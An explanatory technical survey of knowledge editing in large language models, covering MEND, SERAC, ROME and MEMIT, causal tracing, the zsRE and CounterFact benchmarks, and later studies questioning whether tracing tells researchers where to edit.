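# Knowledge editing in large language models: locating and rewriting stored facts

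## What it means to edit a fact, and the first learned editors, 2021–2022

Knowledge editing, or model editing, changes what a trained language model answers about a particular fact while leaving its other answers alone. A model acquires its facts during training, when an optimisation procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. The weights somehow encode facts such as the location of the Space Needle, but nobody can look one up and overwrite it as they could in a database.

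*Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021) gave two reasons for editing the facts a model has stored. Some go out of date, as when a head of state changes, and others are wrong from the start, as when one of the paper's models named "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia. Retraining on corrected text would repair such errors but would require another large training run. Fine-tuning, which continues the training on a few new examples, takes far less computation. However, *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that fine-tuning on a single correction tends to overfit, so the new answer may not carry over to other wordings, and unrelated answers may change. By 2024 the subject was established enough that the MINT workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, listed targeted editing of model knowledge in its call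 for papers (MINT, 2024).

### Facts, layers and criteria

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) tests whether a model has a fact by giving it a prompt containing the subject and relation and checking which object it predicts. An edit replaces the object, for example changing Seattle to Paris. The new triple is deliberately false, so the model is very unlikely to have learned it in training. If the model answers "Paris" after the edit, the edit is almost certainly the cause.

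The models in question are transformers. A transformer splits its prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector, the hidden state, which it updates layer by layer. Each layer adds two contributions to the hidden state of token $i$:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

The attention part, $a$, brings in information from other tokens; in GPT-style models these can only be earlier ones. The feed-forward part, $m$, or MLP layer, processes each token separately through two weight matrices:

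$$\bar{h} = \gamma(h + a), \qquad m = W_{proj}\,\sigma(W_{fc}\,\bar{h})$$

where $h$ is the token's hidden state on entering the layer, $\gamma$ rescales a vector and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. After the final layer the model reads its next word off the last token's hidden state. MEND, the first editor that this section takes apart, changes MLP matrices, as do the later methods ROME and MEMIT.

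A good edit meets three criteria. Efficacy means that the edited model answers "Paris" to the prompt used for the edit. Generalization means that it also does so when the prompt is reworded, for instance as "In which city would you find the Space Needle?" Specificity means that its other answers stay the same, whether the question is about the capital of Namibia or, in a harder case, another landmark in Seattle. Each is easy to achieve alone, since a model that answers "Paris" to everything has perfect efficacy and generalization, and an unedited model has perfect specificity.

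The names for these measures vary from paper to paper. De Cao and colleagues use success rate, equivalence accuracy and retain accuracy, while Mitchell and colleagues use reliability, generality and locality. Mitchell and colleagues also combine efficacy and generalization into edit success, the average accuracy over the edit prompt and its rewordings. They report drawdown instead of specificity. Drawdown measures damage to other outputs, so lower is better.

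Most of the early experiments used a question-answering dataset called zsRE. Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017) built it for *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, to extract facts from text by asking questions about it. Crowd workers wrote question templates for whole relations ("Who is x's spouse?", "Who did x marry?"), and a program filled in the entities. With 1,192 templates for 120 relations, they obtained over 30 million examples. Having several wordings of the same question makes it possible to test whether an edit generalizes, and De Cao and colleagues turned zsRE into an editing dataset, taking plausible but different answers from a model's own lower-ranked guesses. A typical record sets the answer to "Which continent is Mount Andrews on?" to South America, asks the same question in other words, and adds an unrelated question about a character in *EastEnders*. The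 unrelated question is a mild test of specificity, since an edit about a mountain is unlikely to affect an answer about a soap opera.

### Learning to edit

*A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues, 2023) dates the start of the field to 2020 with Editable Neural Networks, a method that trains the model so that a few later steps of fine-tuning will correct a mistake cleanly. This requires further training of the model before any edit is made. De Cao and colleagues instead left the model unchanged and trained a second network, a hypernetwork, to output a weight change for the first. Their KnowledgeEditor takes the question, the old answer and the new one as input and computes how to scale and shift the fine-tuning gradient.

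On zsRE, with the 139-million-parameter model BART-base, fine-tuning all layers made every edit succeed but preserved only 67.6% of the other answers. KnowledgeEditor succeeded on 94.7% of edits and preserved 98.7% of the other answers. A version trained with a limit on the size of the weight change, instead of on the change in the model's outputs, preserved only 46.7%, which suggests that a small change in the weights can greatly change the model's behaviour.

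KnowledgeEditor rarely worked on larger models. Mitchell and colleagues measured an edit success of 0.04 or less on four models of 2.7 to 11 billion parameters. Their own method, MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition), also starts from the fine-tuning gradient, the array of numbers that records how the error would respond to a small change in each weight. A weight matrix with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns has a gradient of 100 million entries, so a network that takes in and outputs full gradients is impractical.

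MEND gets around this with a piece of algebra. Let the matrix $W$ turn an input vector $u$ into $z = Wu$, and let $L$ be the error on the edit, which is large while the model finds "Paris" improbable. Write $\delta$ for the gradient of $L$ with respect to $z$. The single weight $W_{ij}$ affects only the entry $z_i$, and does so in proportion to $u_j$. Hence

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \delta_i u_j, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \nabla_W L = \delta u^{\top}.$$

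The whole gradient is the outer product of two vectors, so 20,000 numbers determine all 100 million entries. (A prompt has several tokens, each with its own pair of vectors, and the full gradient is the sum of their products.)

The editor network takes $u$ and $\delta$, joined end to end, and returns two new vectors of the same lengths, $\tilde{u}$ and $\tilde{\delta}$. Their outer product is the weight change:

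$$\tilde{W} = W - \alpha\,\tilde{\delta}\tilde{u}^{\top}$$

with a step size $\alpha$ that MEND learns for each layer. For a longer prompt MEND transforms each token's pair separately and adds up the results. Before training, the editor network simply returns what it receives, so that MEND begins as ordinary fine-tuning and learns to depart from it. This detail matters a good deal. When Mitchell and colleagues used a random starting point, edit success on a small GPT-2 model fell from 0.86 to 0.27.

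Training the editor takes a large set of example edits. For each one, MEND computes the edited weights and then scores them on two counts:

$$L_{MEND} = c_e\left[-\log p_{\tilde{W}}(y'_e \mid x'_e)\right] + \mathrm{KL}\!\left(p_W(\cdot \mid x_{loc})\,\|\,p_{\tilde{W}}(\cdot \mid x_{loc})\right)$$

The first term is small if the edited model gives the new answer $y'_e$ to a rewording $x'_e$ of the edit prompt. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the edit changes the model's output probabilities on an unrelated question $x_{loc}$. The constant $c_e$ is 0.1. Training updates only the editor's parameters; the language model stays unchanged until someone requests an edit. The training takes less than a day on one GPU, even for models with more than 10 billion parameters.

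MEND performed well on single edits, though its lead over fine-tuning varied. On zsRE questions, its edit success with T5-XL (2.8 billion parameters) was 0.88, against 0.58 for fine-tuning. With T5-XXL (11 billion), the scores were 0.89 and 0.87. GPT-J (6 billion) was tested on a different task, continuing a Wikipedia passage with ten prescribed tokens. MEND scored 0.88 and fine-tuning 0.80, and fine-tuning did about four times as much damage to the model's predictions of other text.

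Mitchell and colleagues used MEND to edit a T5 model so that it would answer that Opel makes the Astra. The edited model still answered correctly that Ford makes the Mustang, but it now named Opel as the maker of the Ford F-150 and the Volkswagen Golf, both of which it had got right before. They attributed these errors to MEND's training, in which the unrelated questions were drawn at random from the dataset and almost none were similar enough to the edit for the editor to learn which answers to leave unchanged.

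*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that the usual way of testing edits inflates the scores. Editing papers usually use teacher forcing, in which the tester gives the model the correct answer's earlier tokens as it produces the later ones, and they cut off the output at the length of the correct answer. A model that would otherwise have got the first word wrong, or gone on to contradict itself, can still get most of the credit. When the edited model had to answer freely, with another language model as judge, MEND's efficacy on zsRE fell from 0.967 to 0.288 on Llama-2-7b-chat and from 0.977 to 0.719 on Mistral-7b. Because the drop varies so much between models, no single correction can be applied to the older scores.

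A second lenient measure requires only that the new answer become more probable than the old one. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) reports that MEND scores 51.5% on that measure after 1,000 edits made at once, and 1.8% when the model has to generate the answer. Teacher forcing is still widespread in editing research, according to *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026).

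Another weakness of MEND is that it learns to transform the gradients of one particular set of weights, and every edit moves the model away from that set. Mazzia and colleagues warn that MEND deteriorates over successive edits until it can no longer edit. *HiEdit* (2026) describes two successors that try to handle many edits. MALMEN fits one joint update to a large batch of edits by least squares, while RLEdit trains the hypernetwork by reinforcement learning on the whole sequence of edits. MEND's decomposition of the gradient is also still in use. For example, *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) adapts MEND's editor to models that take images as well as text.

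### SERAC: keeping the edits outside the model

The Stanford group behind MEND soon came to doubt that an editor should start from the gradient. In *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) argued that the gradient carries too little information about which other questions an edit should affect. Their new editor, SERAC, stores each edit as text, such as "Where is the Space Needle? Paris", in a memory outside the language model and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

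When a new question $x$ arrives, a small network called the scope classifier compares it with every stored edit and estimates the probability that the question falls under that edit. SERAC takes the edit $z^*$ with the highest probability, $\beta$, and applies a simple rule:

$$\tilde{f}(x) = \begin{cases} f_{base}(x) & \text{if } \beta < 0.5 \\ h(z^*, x) & \text{if } \beta \geq 0.5 \end{cases}$$

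If the classifier's score is below 0.5, the original model, $f_{base}$, answers as usual. If the score is 0.5 or higher, a second small model, $h$, answers instead, taking the text of the edit and the question as input. The group calls $h$ the counterfactual model because it answers as though the edit were true. The two small networks are trained separately. The classifier learns from pairs of edits and questions labelled "related" or "unrelated", and the counterfactual model learns from related questions and their correct answers.

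To test this, Mitchell and colleagues made a harder version of zsRE. After the Paris edit, for example, a hard question might be "True or false: the Space Needle is in Seattle". The right answer is now "False", a word that does not appear in the edit. They also included unrelated questions that look related, such as a question about one warship after an edit about another. In a third task, fact-checking, the model had to judge whether a claim holds given updated evidence. They tested each editor with 10 edits at once. The table gives edit success, with drawdown in brackets.

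| Task | Fine-tuning | MEND | Cache lookup | SERAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic questions | 0.572 (0.054) | 0.823 (0.187) | 0.944 (0.051) | 0.986 (0.009) |
| Hard questions | 0.321 (0.109) | 0.478 (0.255) | 0.515 (0.132) | 0.913 (0.028) |
| Fact-checking | 0.601 (0.002) | 0.598 (0.021) | 0.565 (0.01) | 0.877 (0.051) |

The cache lookup is a crude method that stores the model's internal representation of each edited question and repeats the stored answer whenever a new question is close enough. It beat MEND on the basic zsRE questions, which mostly require recognising a paraphrase. Repeating a stored answer is not enough on the hard questions, where SERAC leads by a wide margin. The counterfactual model also contributes to SERAC's results. When the group passed the retrieved edit to the original T5-large model instead, edit success on the basic questions was only 0.487.

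SERAC lost almost nothing when given 75 edits at once, while MEND failed, with its drawdown exceeding its edit success. Mitchell and colleagues had reported a success of 0.78 for the same number of edits in the MEND paper, but that experiment used the smaller BART-base and trained MEND on batches of 75. The later one used T5-large and editors trained on one or ten edits at a time. The number of edits MEND can handle probably depends on how many it was trained to make at once, which is a weakness in a tool for corrections that arrive unpredictably. SERAC also did better on GPT-J without large batches, with a success rate on zsRE of 90.2% against 45.6% for MEND, according to figures that Mazzia and colleagues adapt from another group's comparison.

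SERAC's errors are easy to trace because a scope classifier decides whether an edit applies and a separate counterfactual model works out what follows from it. On hard questions that an edit should affect, the counterfactual model was right 98.7% of the time and the classifier only 85.5%. In fact-checking, the classifier was right 70.6% of the time on claims that resembled an edit but fell outside its scope. Most errors therefore came from the classifier. A classifier that reads the edit and the question together, instead of comparing a summary vector of each, needs more computation but raised edit success on the hard questions from 0.921 to 0.983.

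Keeping edits outside the model has advantages. The same trained SERAC worked on T5 models of several sizes without retraining, and the order in which edits arrive makes no difference. But the original weights still hold Seattle, so anyone who runs the model without its wrapper will get the old answer. The rule also retrieves only one edit, so the counterfactual model will receive only one even when a question depends on two.

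The memory also grows with every edit. At about 3 kilobytes each, a million edits would take up only some 3 gigabytes. The larger problem is that each edit adds another text that the classifier can wrongly match to a question. Mitchell and colleagues conceded that under continuous editing the memory "may grow without bound". They suggested periodically training a copy of the language model to imitate the whole system and then emptying the memory, which would put the edits into the model's weights after all.

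## Locating facts and rewriting weights with ROME and MEMIT, 2022

MEND and SERAC work without anyone knowing where in the network "Seattle" comes from. Meng and colleagues began by searching GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, for the internal states that matter most when it recalls a fact. They then built an editor, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), that changes the weights there. Its successor, MEMIT, edits thousands of facts at once. Researchers call this family of methods locate-then-edit.

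### Causal tracing

The search method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on one prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and predicts "Seattle". The experimenter records the hidden state of every token at every layer.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors that represent the subject's tokens before they enter the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the token vectors themselves. It wipes out most of the information about the subject, and "Seattle" becomes much less probable.
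3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the experimenter overwrites one hidden state, at one token and one layer, with its value from the clean run. All later computation proceeds as usual.

If "Seattle" becomes probable again, the restored state carried information that the prediction depends on. The indirect effect of the state $h_i^{(l)}$ measures the recovery:

$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{*,\ \text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

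Here $o$ is the correct object and the star marks a run with a corrupted subject. Meng and colleagues averaged this over 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. Noise lowered the average probability of the correct object from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the state at layer 15 of the last subject token raised it by 8.7 percentage points, so one vector out of several hundred recovered nearly half of the loss. Nobody had previously reported this peak at the end of the subject's name. Restoring states in the final layers at the last prompt token also had a strong effect, as expected, because the model predicts the next word from that token.

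A hidden state includes everything that the earlier layers have added, so this result alone does not show whether the effect comes from the MLP layers or from attention. Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, the average indirect effect peaked at 6.6% for the MLP layers and 1.6% for attention. They also restored a hidden state while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of it. Holding the attention outputs fixed produced no such pattern. The answer evidently depends on how the MLP layers between these lower and higher states process the subject.

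From this, Meng and colleagues hypothesized that the hidden state at the last token of "Space Needle" encodes which subject the prompt is about. In their account, the middle MLP layers take in that encoding and add stored properties of the subject, and attention in higher layers then copies the relevant information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. In some of their own examples, though, an earlier token of the subject is decisive, such as "Mitsubishi" in a prompt about the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric and "Windows" in one about the maker of Windows Media Player.

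The size of the peak depends on how the prompt is corrupted and on how many layers are restored at once. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, replaced the noise with a different subject, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, so the corrupted prompt was still ordinary text. The peak in GPT-2 XL's MLP layers was two to five times higher with noise than with a swapped subject. They suspect that noise, which was absent from the model's training, also disrupts its other computations, but they do not call the original result an illusion. Restoring several layers together had 1.4 to 1.75 times the summed effect of restoring the same layers one by one, and single layers showed only a weak peak around layer 15. The 6.6% is therefore evidence about a range of layers, but poor evidence about any one of them. The traced layer for an individual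 fact can also change with the prompt's wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which describes a tool for inspecting such traces, reports that the layer for the Space Needle moved from 18 to 14 when "is located in downtown" became "You can find the Space Needle in downtown".

Later studies found the same site in most newer models but disagree about Qwen. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, traced facts in 17 models and found the early MLP pattern in the GPT and LLaMA families. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model derived from Qwen, the earliest attention layers contributed more. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, also saw an early attention effect in Qwen2.5-7B, but they found that the main site was still the MLP layers at the last subject token. Choe and colleagues' main Qwen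 results come from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which may explain the difference. Park and Jo found the same site in two diffusion models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right, though the effect was weaker and more spread out.

### MLP layers as memories

Causal tracing concerns activations, the temporary vectors that a prompt produces. Editing changes weights, so it also requires an account of how an MLP layer's weights could hold a fact. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) had proposed that each neuron in the layer is a small memory. Its row in the first weight matrix acts as a key that responds to certain inputs, and its row in the second holds a value that the layer adds to its output in proportion to that response. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and showed human annotators the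 25 text fragments that activated each key most. The annotators found at least one recurring pattern for every key, such as text about television shows or phrases ending in a range of times. But a typical input activated hundreds of memories per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual memory.

ROME uses a different version of the idea, in which the key is the whole vector $k$ that enters the second matrix $W_{proj}$ and the value is the vector $v$ that comes out. It does not assign facts to neurons. The matrix then works as a linear associative memory, a model of memory from the 1970s. If the columns of $K$ are all the stored keys and the columns of $V$ are their values, training should have found a $W$ for which $WK \approx V$. A fact about the Space Needle is one such pair, and editing it means giving the same key a new value.

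### Writing one new pair

ROME makes an edit in three steps.

ROME first computes the key $k_*$ for the subject. The vector that enters $W_{proj}$ at the end of "Space Needle" varies with the preceding words, so ROME puts short random texts in front of the name and averages the resulting vectors. For GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues used 20 such texts and edited layer 18, near the centre of the MLP effect. Leaving the texts out lowered ROME's combined score, explained below, from 89.2 to 86.1.

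ROME then searches for the value $v_*$ without changing any weights. It substitutes a trial vector for the layer's output at the last subject token and adjusts that vector by gradient descent until the model predicts "Paris". A penalty keeps the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" close to the original, so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower.

The last step inserts the pair. ROME looks for a new matrix $\hat{W}$ that makes $\|\hat{W}K - V\|^2$ as small as possible while satisfying $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$ exactly. The solution is

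$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

where $W$ is the old $W_{proj}$ and $C = KK^{\top}$ records how often, and how strongly, the stored keys point in each direction. The numerator of $\Lambda$ is the gap between the value that ROME wants and the value that the old matrix gives. The denominator is a single number that scales the change so that it closes the gap exactly. Since the change is again an outer product of two vectors, it has rank one, hence the method's name.

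If training has left $W$ at the least-squares optimum, then $WC = VK^{\top}$. Adding the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier $\Lambda$ gives $\hat{W}C = VK^{\top} + \Lambda k_*^{\top}$. Subtracting the first equation from the second eliminates $V$ and gives $(\hat{W} - W)C = \Lambda k_*^{\top}$, and multiplying by $C^{-1}$ gives the update. ROME therefore needs only $C$, not a list of what the layer stores. Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ once by running Wikipedia text through the model. A sample is enough because the overall scale of $C$ cancels out.

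A layer with two-dimensional keys and values shows what $C$ does. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, $k_* = (1, 1)$ and $v_* = (1, 3)$, and suppose that the layer already stores four keys equal to $(1, 0)$ and one equal to $(0, 1)$, so that $C$ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1. Then $C^{-1}k_* = (0.25, 1)$, the denominator is 1.25, the gap is $(0, 2)$ and $\Lambda = (0, 1.6)$. The new matrix is

$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1.6 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 2.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

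It maps $(1, 1)$ to $(1, 3)$, as required. The output for the common key $(1, 0)$ changes by 0.4 and the output for the rare key $(0, 1)$ by 1.6. If $C$ were the identity, both would change by 1. The squared changes over the five stored keys total 3.2 with the true $C$ and 5 with the identity. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes ROME's update in general as the one that adds the least variance to the layer's output on ordinary text, if the keys follow a normal distribution. Outputs for common keys still change, however, and because ROME limits side effects only on average, the output for a subject whose key resembles that of the Space Needle can still change substantially.

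An edit takes about two seconds on GPT-2 XL and doesn't require training an editor model first. MEND does require this training, but each edit then takes only about a tenth of a second.

### CounterFact

zsRE tests specificity only mildly, using unrelated questions. Every editor that Meng and colleagues tried on it kept specificity within about one point of the unedited model's score, including editors that did obvious damage elsewhere. They therefore built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 records, each specifying a false fact for the editor to insert. One record changes the American football player Percy Snow from a linebacker to a goaltender. It contains the edit prompt, two rewordings and ten neighborhood prompts about other linebackers. Some rewordings begin with an irrelevant sentence, as in "It is found in the Indomalayan realm. Percy Snow plays in the position of".

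Each of the three main scores compares the probabilities the model gives to the new object and the true one. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new object is more probable. Generalization is the same share for the reworded prompts. Specificity is the share of neighborhood prompts on which the true object is still more probable. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a single low score pulls it down sharply. The table shows results for GPT-2 XL with one edit at a time.

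| Editor | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

Each of the other editors loses either generalization or specificity, and MEND loses much of both. Training MEND on CounterFact itself made it worse overall, raising generalization to 97.0 but lowering specificity to 5.5. ROME's specificity is less than three points below the unedited model's.

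Comparing two probabilities is a lenient test, but ROME's efficacy would also be high under a stricter one. On the edit prompts, the new object's probability exceeded the true one's by 97.9 percentage points on average, so the model would nearly always have produced it. The margin on rewordings was smaller, at 62.7 points. On neighborhood prompts, the true object led by only 4.2 points, compared with 5.0 before editing, so a small disturbance can reverse the order. CounterFact is also easy in that it contains few tests of longer answers. Park and Jo found that 20,534 of its 20,877 new objects are a single token for LLaMA-3.

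Text generated by the edited models shows more of an edit's effects. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine. The edit did not change the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan, whereas MEND's edit made the model describe Millikan as a medical scientist. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from models edited by ROME and by limited fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's texts as more consistent with the new fact, but found them somewhat less fluent. Some edits also changed what kind of thing the model described the subject as. After ROME made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, GPT-2 XL described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

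### MEMIT: thousands of facts in one update

Meng and colleagues intended ROME as an instrument for studying how models store facts, and it inserts one pair at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, turned it into a method for batch editing, MEMIT. Instead of requiring the new pair to hold exactly, MEMIT minimises the total squared error over the old pairs and all the new ones together. The resulting change to the old matrix $W_0$ is

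$$\Delta = RK_1^{\top}(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

The columns of $K_1$ are the keys of the new facts. The matrix $R = M_1 - W_0K_1$ contains the differences between the desired values, $M_1$, and those the old matrix produces. $C_0$ serves the same purpose as $C$, but its scale no longer cancels. MEMIT sets $C_0$ to $\lambda$ times the average of $kk^{\top}$ over ordinary text, where $\lambda$ controls the weight of the old memories relative to the new ones. On GPT-J, $\lambda$ was 15,000. Raising it improved specificity but lowered efficacy and generalization.

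MEMIT's softer requirement makes the edit less complete but disturbs the stored pairs less, as the small example above shows. With the same key, value and $C_0$ = diag(4, 1), MEMIT's formula changes the bottom row of the matrix by $(0.22, 0.89)$ instead of $(0.4, 1.6)$. The common key's output moves by only 0.22, but the new key yields $(1, 2.11)$ instead of $(1, 3)$.

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) showed that ROME and MEMIT solve the same problem, preserving the outputs for old keys while memorising new ones. They differ only in that ROME requires the new ones to be memorised exactly and MEMIT does not. With single edits in a single layer of GPT-J, both had a combined score of 92.34. Gupta and colleagues also derived EMMET, a batch version of ROME that keeps the exact constraint. EMMET performed much like MEMIT on batches of up to 10,000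 facts, so the exact constraint is not what limited ROME to one fact.

MEMIT's other change is to spread each edit over several layers. To choose them, Meng and colleagues repeated the severing test on GPT-J and chose layers 3 to 8, where corrupting the MLP outputs mattered most. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) later used a similar test on Gemma-2-2B and arrived at layers 3 to 10. For each fact, MEMIT first finds the hidden state at the last of these layers that would make the model give the new answer. On GPT-J, it then works upwards from layer 3, which supplies a sixth of the required change. Because changing one layer alters the keys in all the layers above it, MEMIT runs the model again to see how much is still missing. It has layer 4 supply a fifth of that, and continues this way until layer 8 supplies whatever remains. Gupta and colleagues found that a single layer of GPT-J could take batches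 of up to 4,096 facts and that spreading the edits helped with larger batches, but spreading did not help on Llama-2-7B.

The largest test used 10,000 CounterFact edits on GPT-J. MEMIT and MEND made them together, while ROME applied them one after another.

| Editor | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 22.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 67.6 |
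| MEND | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 | 23.1 |
| ROME, one fact at a time | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 50.3 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 85.8 |

MEND's specificity stayed high because it changed almost nothing. ROME's scores were what random choice between the two objects would produce, and its decline had begun by 32 edits, an early sign of the damage that long sequences of edits do. Fine-tuning scored reasonably well, but the model it produced wrote highly repetitive text. MEMIT's text was nearly as varied as the unedited model's. However, MEMIT lowered specificity from 83.5 to 73.7, so the model came to favor a false answer over the true one on roughly one neighborhood prompt in ten. On the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, MEMIT's combined score was 82.0.

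MEMIT took about seven and a half hours to make the 10,000 edits on GPT-J, mostly to find the target hidden states one at a time. Estimating $C_0$ takes additional time. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the original procedure uses about 44 million key vectors per layer, or 36 hours on one GPU for GPT-J. The paper shows that most of this computation is unnecessary. The formula requires an invertible matrix, which takes about as many independent keys as there are entries in each key (16,384 in GPT-J). Using twice that number gave nearly the same editing scores as the full 44 million. Llama-2-7B needed ten times its minimum, which is still under 0.3% of the original amount.

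CounterFact edits are false by design, but Meng and colleagues also used MEMIT to add true facts. On 10,000 zsRE facts, scored by whether the new answer was the model's top prediction, efficacy was 96.7% and generalization 89.7%. They also edited GPT-J to add the constellations of 289 stars, which raised its accuracy on these from 53% to 86%.

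## Where edits work and what follows from them: tests since 2023

ROME edits the layers that causal tracing identifies, and its edits usually succeed. To test whether they succeed because of their location, Meng and colleagues applied ROME to GPT-2 XL at many combinations of layer and token and averaged the scores over CounterFact records. Edits at the last subject token did best, with both generalization and specificity peaking in the middle layers. Generalization was highest at layer 18, within the range that tracing had marked as important. Edits at earlier or later tokens generalized poorly, changed answers they should have left alone, or both. Editing attention weights in the late layers made the model repeat the new answer, but the change did not carry over to other wordings.

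These results are averages, and individual facts differ. If the trace of one fact peaks at layer 20, the averages do not show whether to edit that layer or the usual middle layer.

### Choosing a layer fact by fact

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, investigated this with GPT-J, which has 28 layers. They took 652 CounterFact facts that the model completes correctly and traced each one. Many traces peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range where ROME and MEMIT make their edits, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. They then used ROME to edit every fact at nine different layers, one layer at a time, and gave each edit a rewrite score:

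$$\frac{p_{after}(o^*) - p_{before}(o^*)}{1 - p_{before}(o^*)}$$

Here $o^*$ is the new, false object. A score of 1 means the edited model assigns it a probability of 1. The tracing effect for the same fact and layer was the share of the true answer's lost probability recovered by restoring five neighbouring MLP layers.

If knowing where a model stores a fact helps to edit it, the tracing effect and the rewrite score should rise together. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, their correlation was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to predict the rewrite score. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and both together explained 94.8%.

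These percentages need care because ROME almost always works. Its average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, layer 28. That leaves little variation between facts for tracing to explain, and much of the 94.7% presumably reflects the poor results at layer 28. But Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they scored generalization and specificity, where ROME has more room to fail. The conclusion also held for GPT-2 XL, for zsRE, and for another method of locating facts, which sets internal states to zero.

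Perhaps tracing is a better guide to some other kind of edit. Hase and colleagues devised four tasks that resemble it more closely. With the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", an ordinary edit replaces Spain with Sweden. The altered tasks were:

- Tracing reversal: make the model give the answer it gave when noise hid the subject.
- Fact erasure: make "Spain" less probable.
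- Fact amplification: make "Spain" more probable than it already is.
- Fact forcing: add noise to the subject, as tracing does, and change the weights until the model answers "Spain" anyway.

The experiments used ROME, MEMIT and two versions of fine-tuning on each task. Adding the tracing effect to the regression raised the explained variance by at most 3.2 percentage points. The relationship was clearest for fact forcing with fine-tuning, which imitates tracing most closely and has the least practical use. Even in that case, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

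Hase and colleagues suggest that editing one layer can override a fact stored in others. Each layer adds to the hidden state, so a strong enough contribution from one layer could outweigh those of five or ten others. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This fits the earlier conjecture by Meng and colleagues that any middle MLP layer could hold any fact. It also leaves a puzzle, because later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones, and arbitrarily rearranging layers badly damages a model. Hase and colleagues left the proposal for others to test.

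The experiment by Hase and colleagues refutes the assumption that tracing a fact shows which layer to edit. It doesn't overturn the case for editing at the last subject token, where ROME works better on average, although nobody had tested the choice of token for individual facts. Tracing may also correctly identify where the model's hidden states carry a fact, but where best to intervene is a separate question. The evidence comes from short English prompts and two models, the larger with 6 billion parameters, and the researchers warn that larger models may behave differently.

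### Other locations, longer answers

Causal tracing ranks components by their effect on the model's output. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argued in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that this ranking favours the wrong components. They shared the view of Meng and colleagues that MLP layers look up a fact and later components extract it. Methods based on output effects tend to select the later components. Editing those may block one route to the old answer but leave the fact in the hidden state, so the model can still retrieve it when a question is asked in another format.

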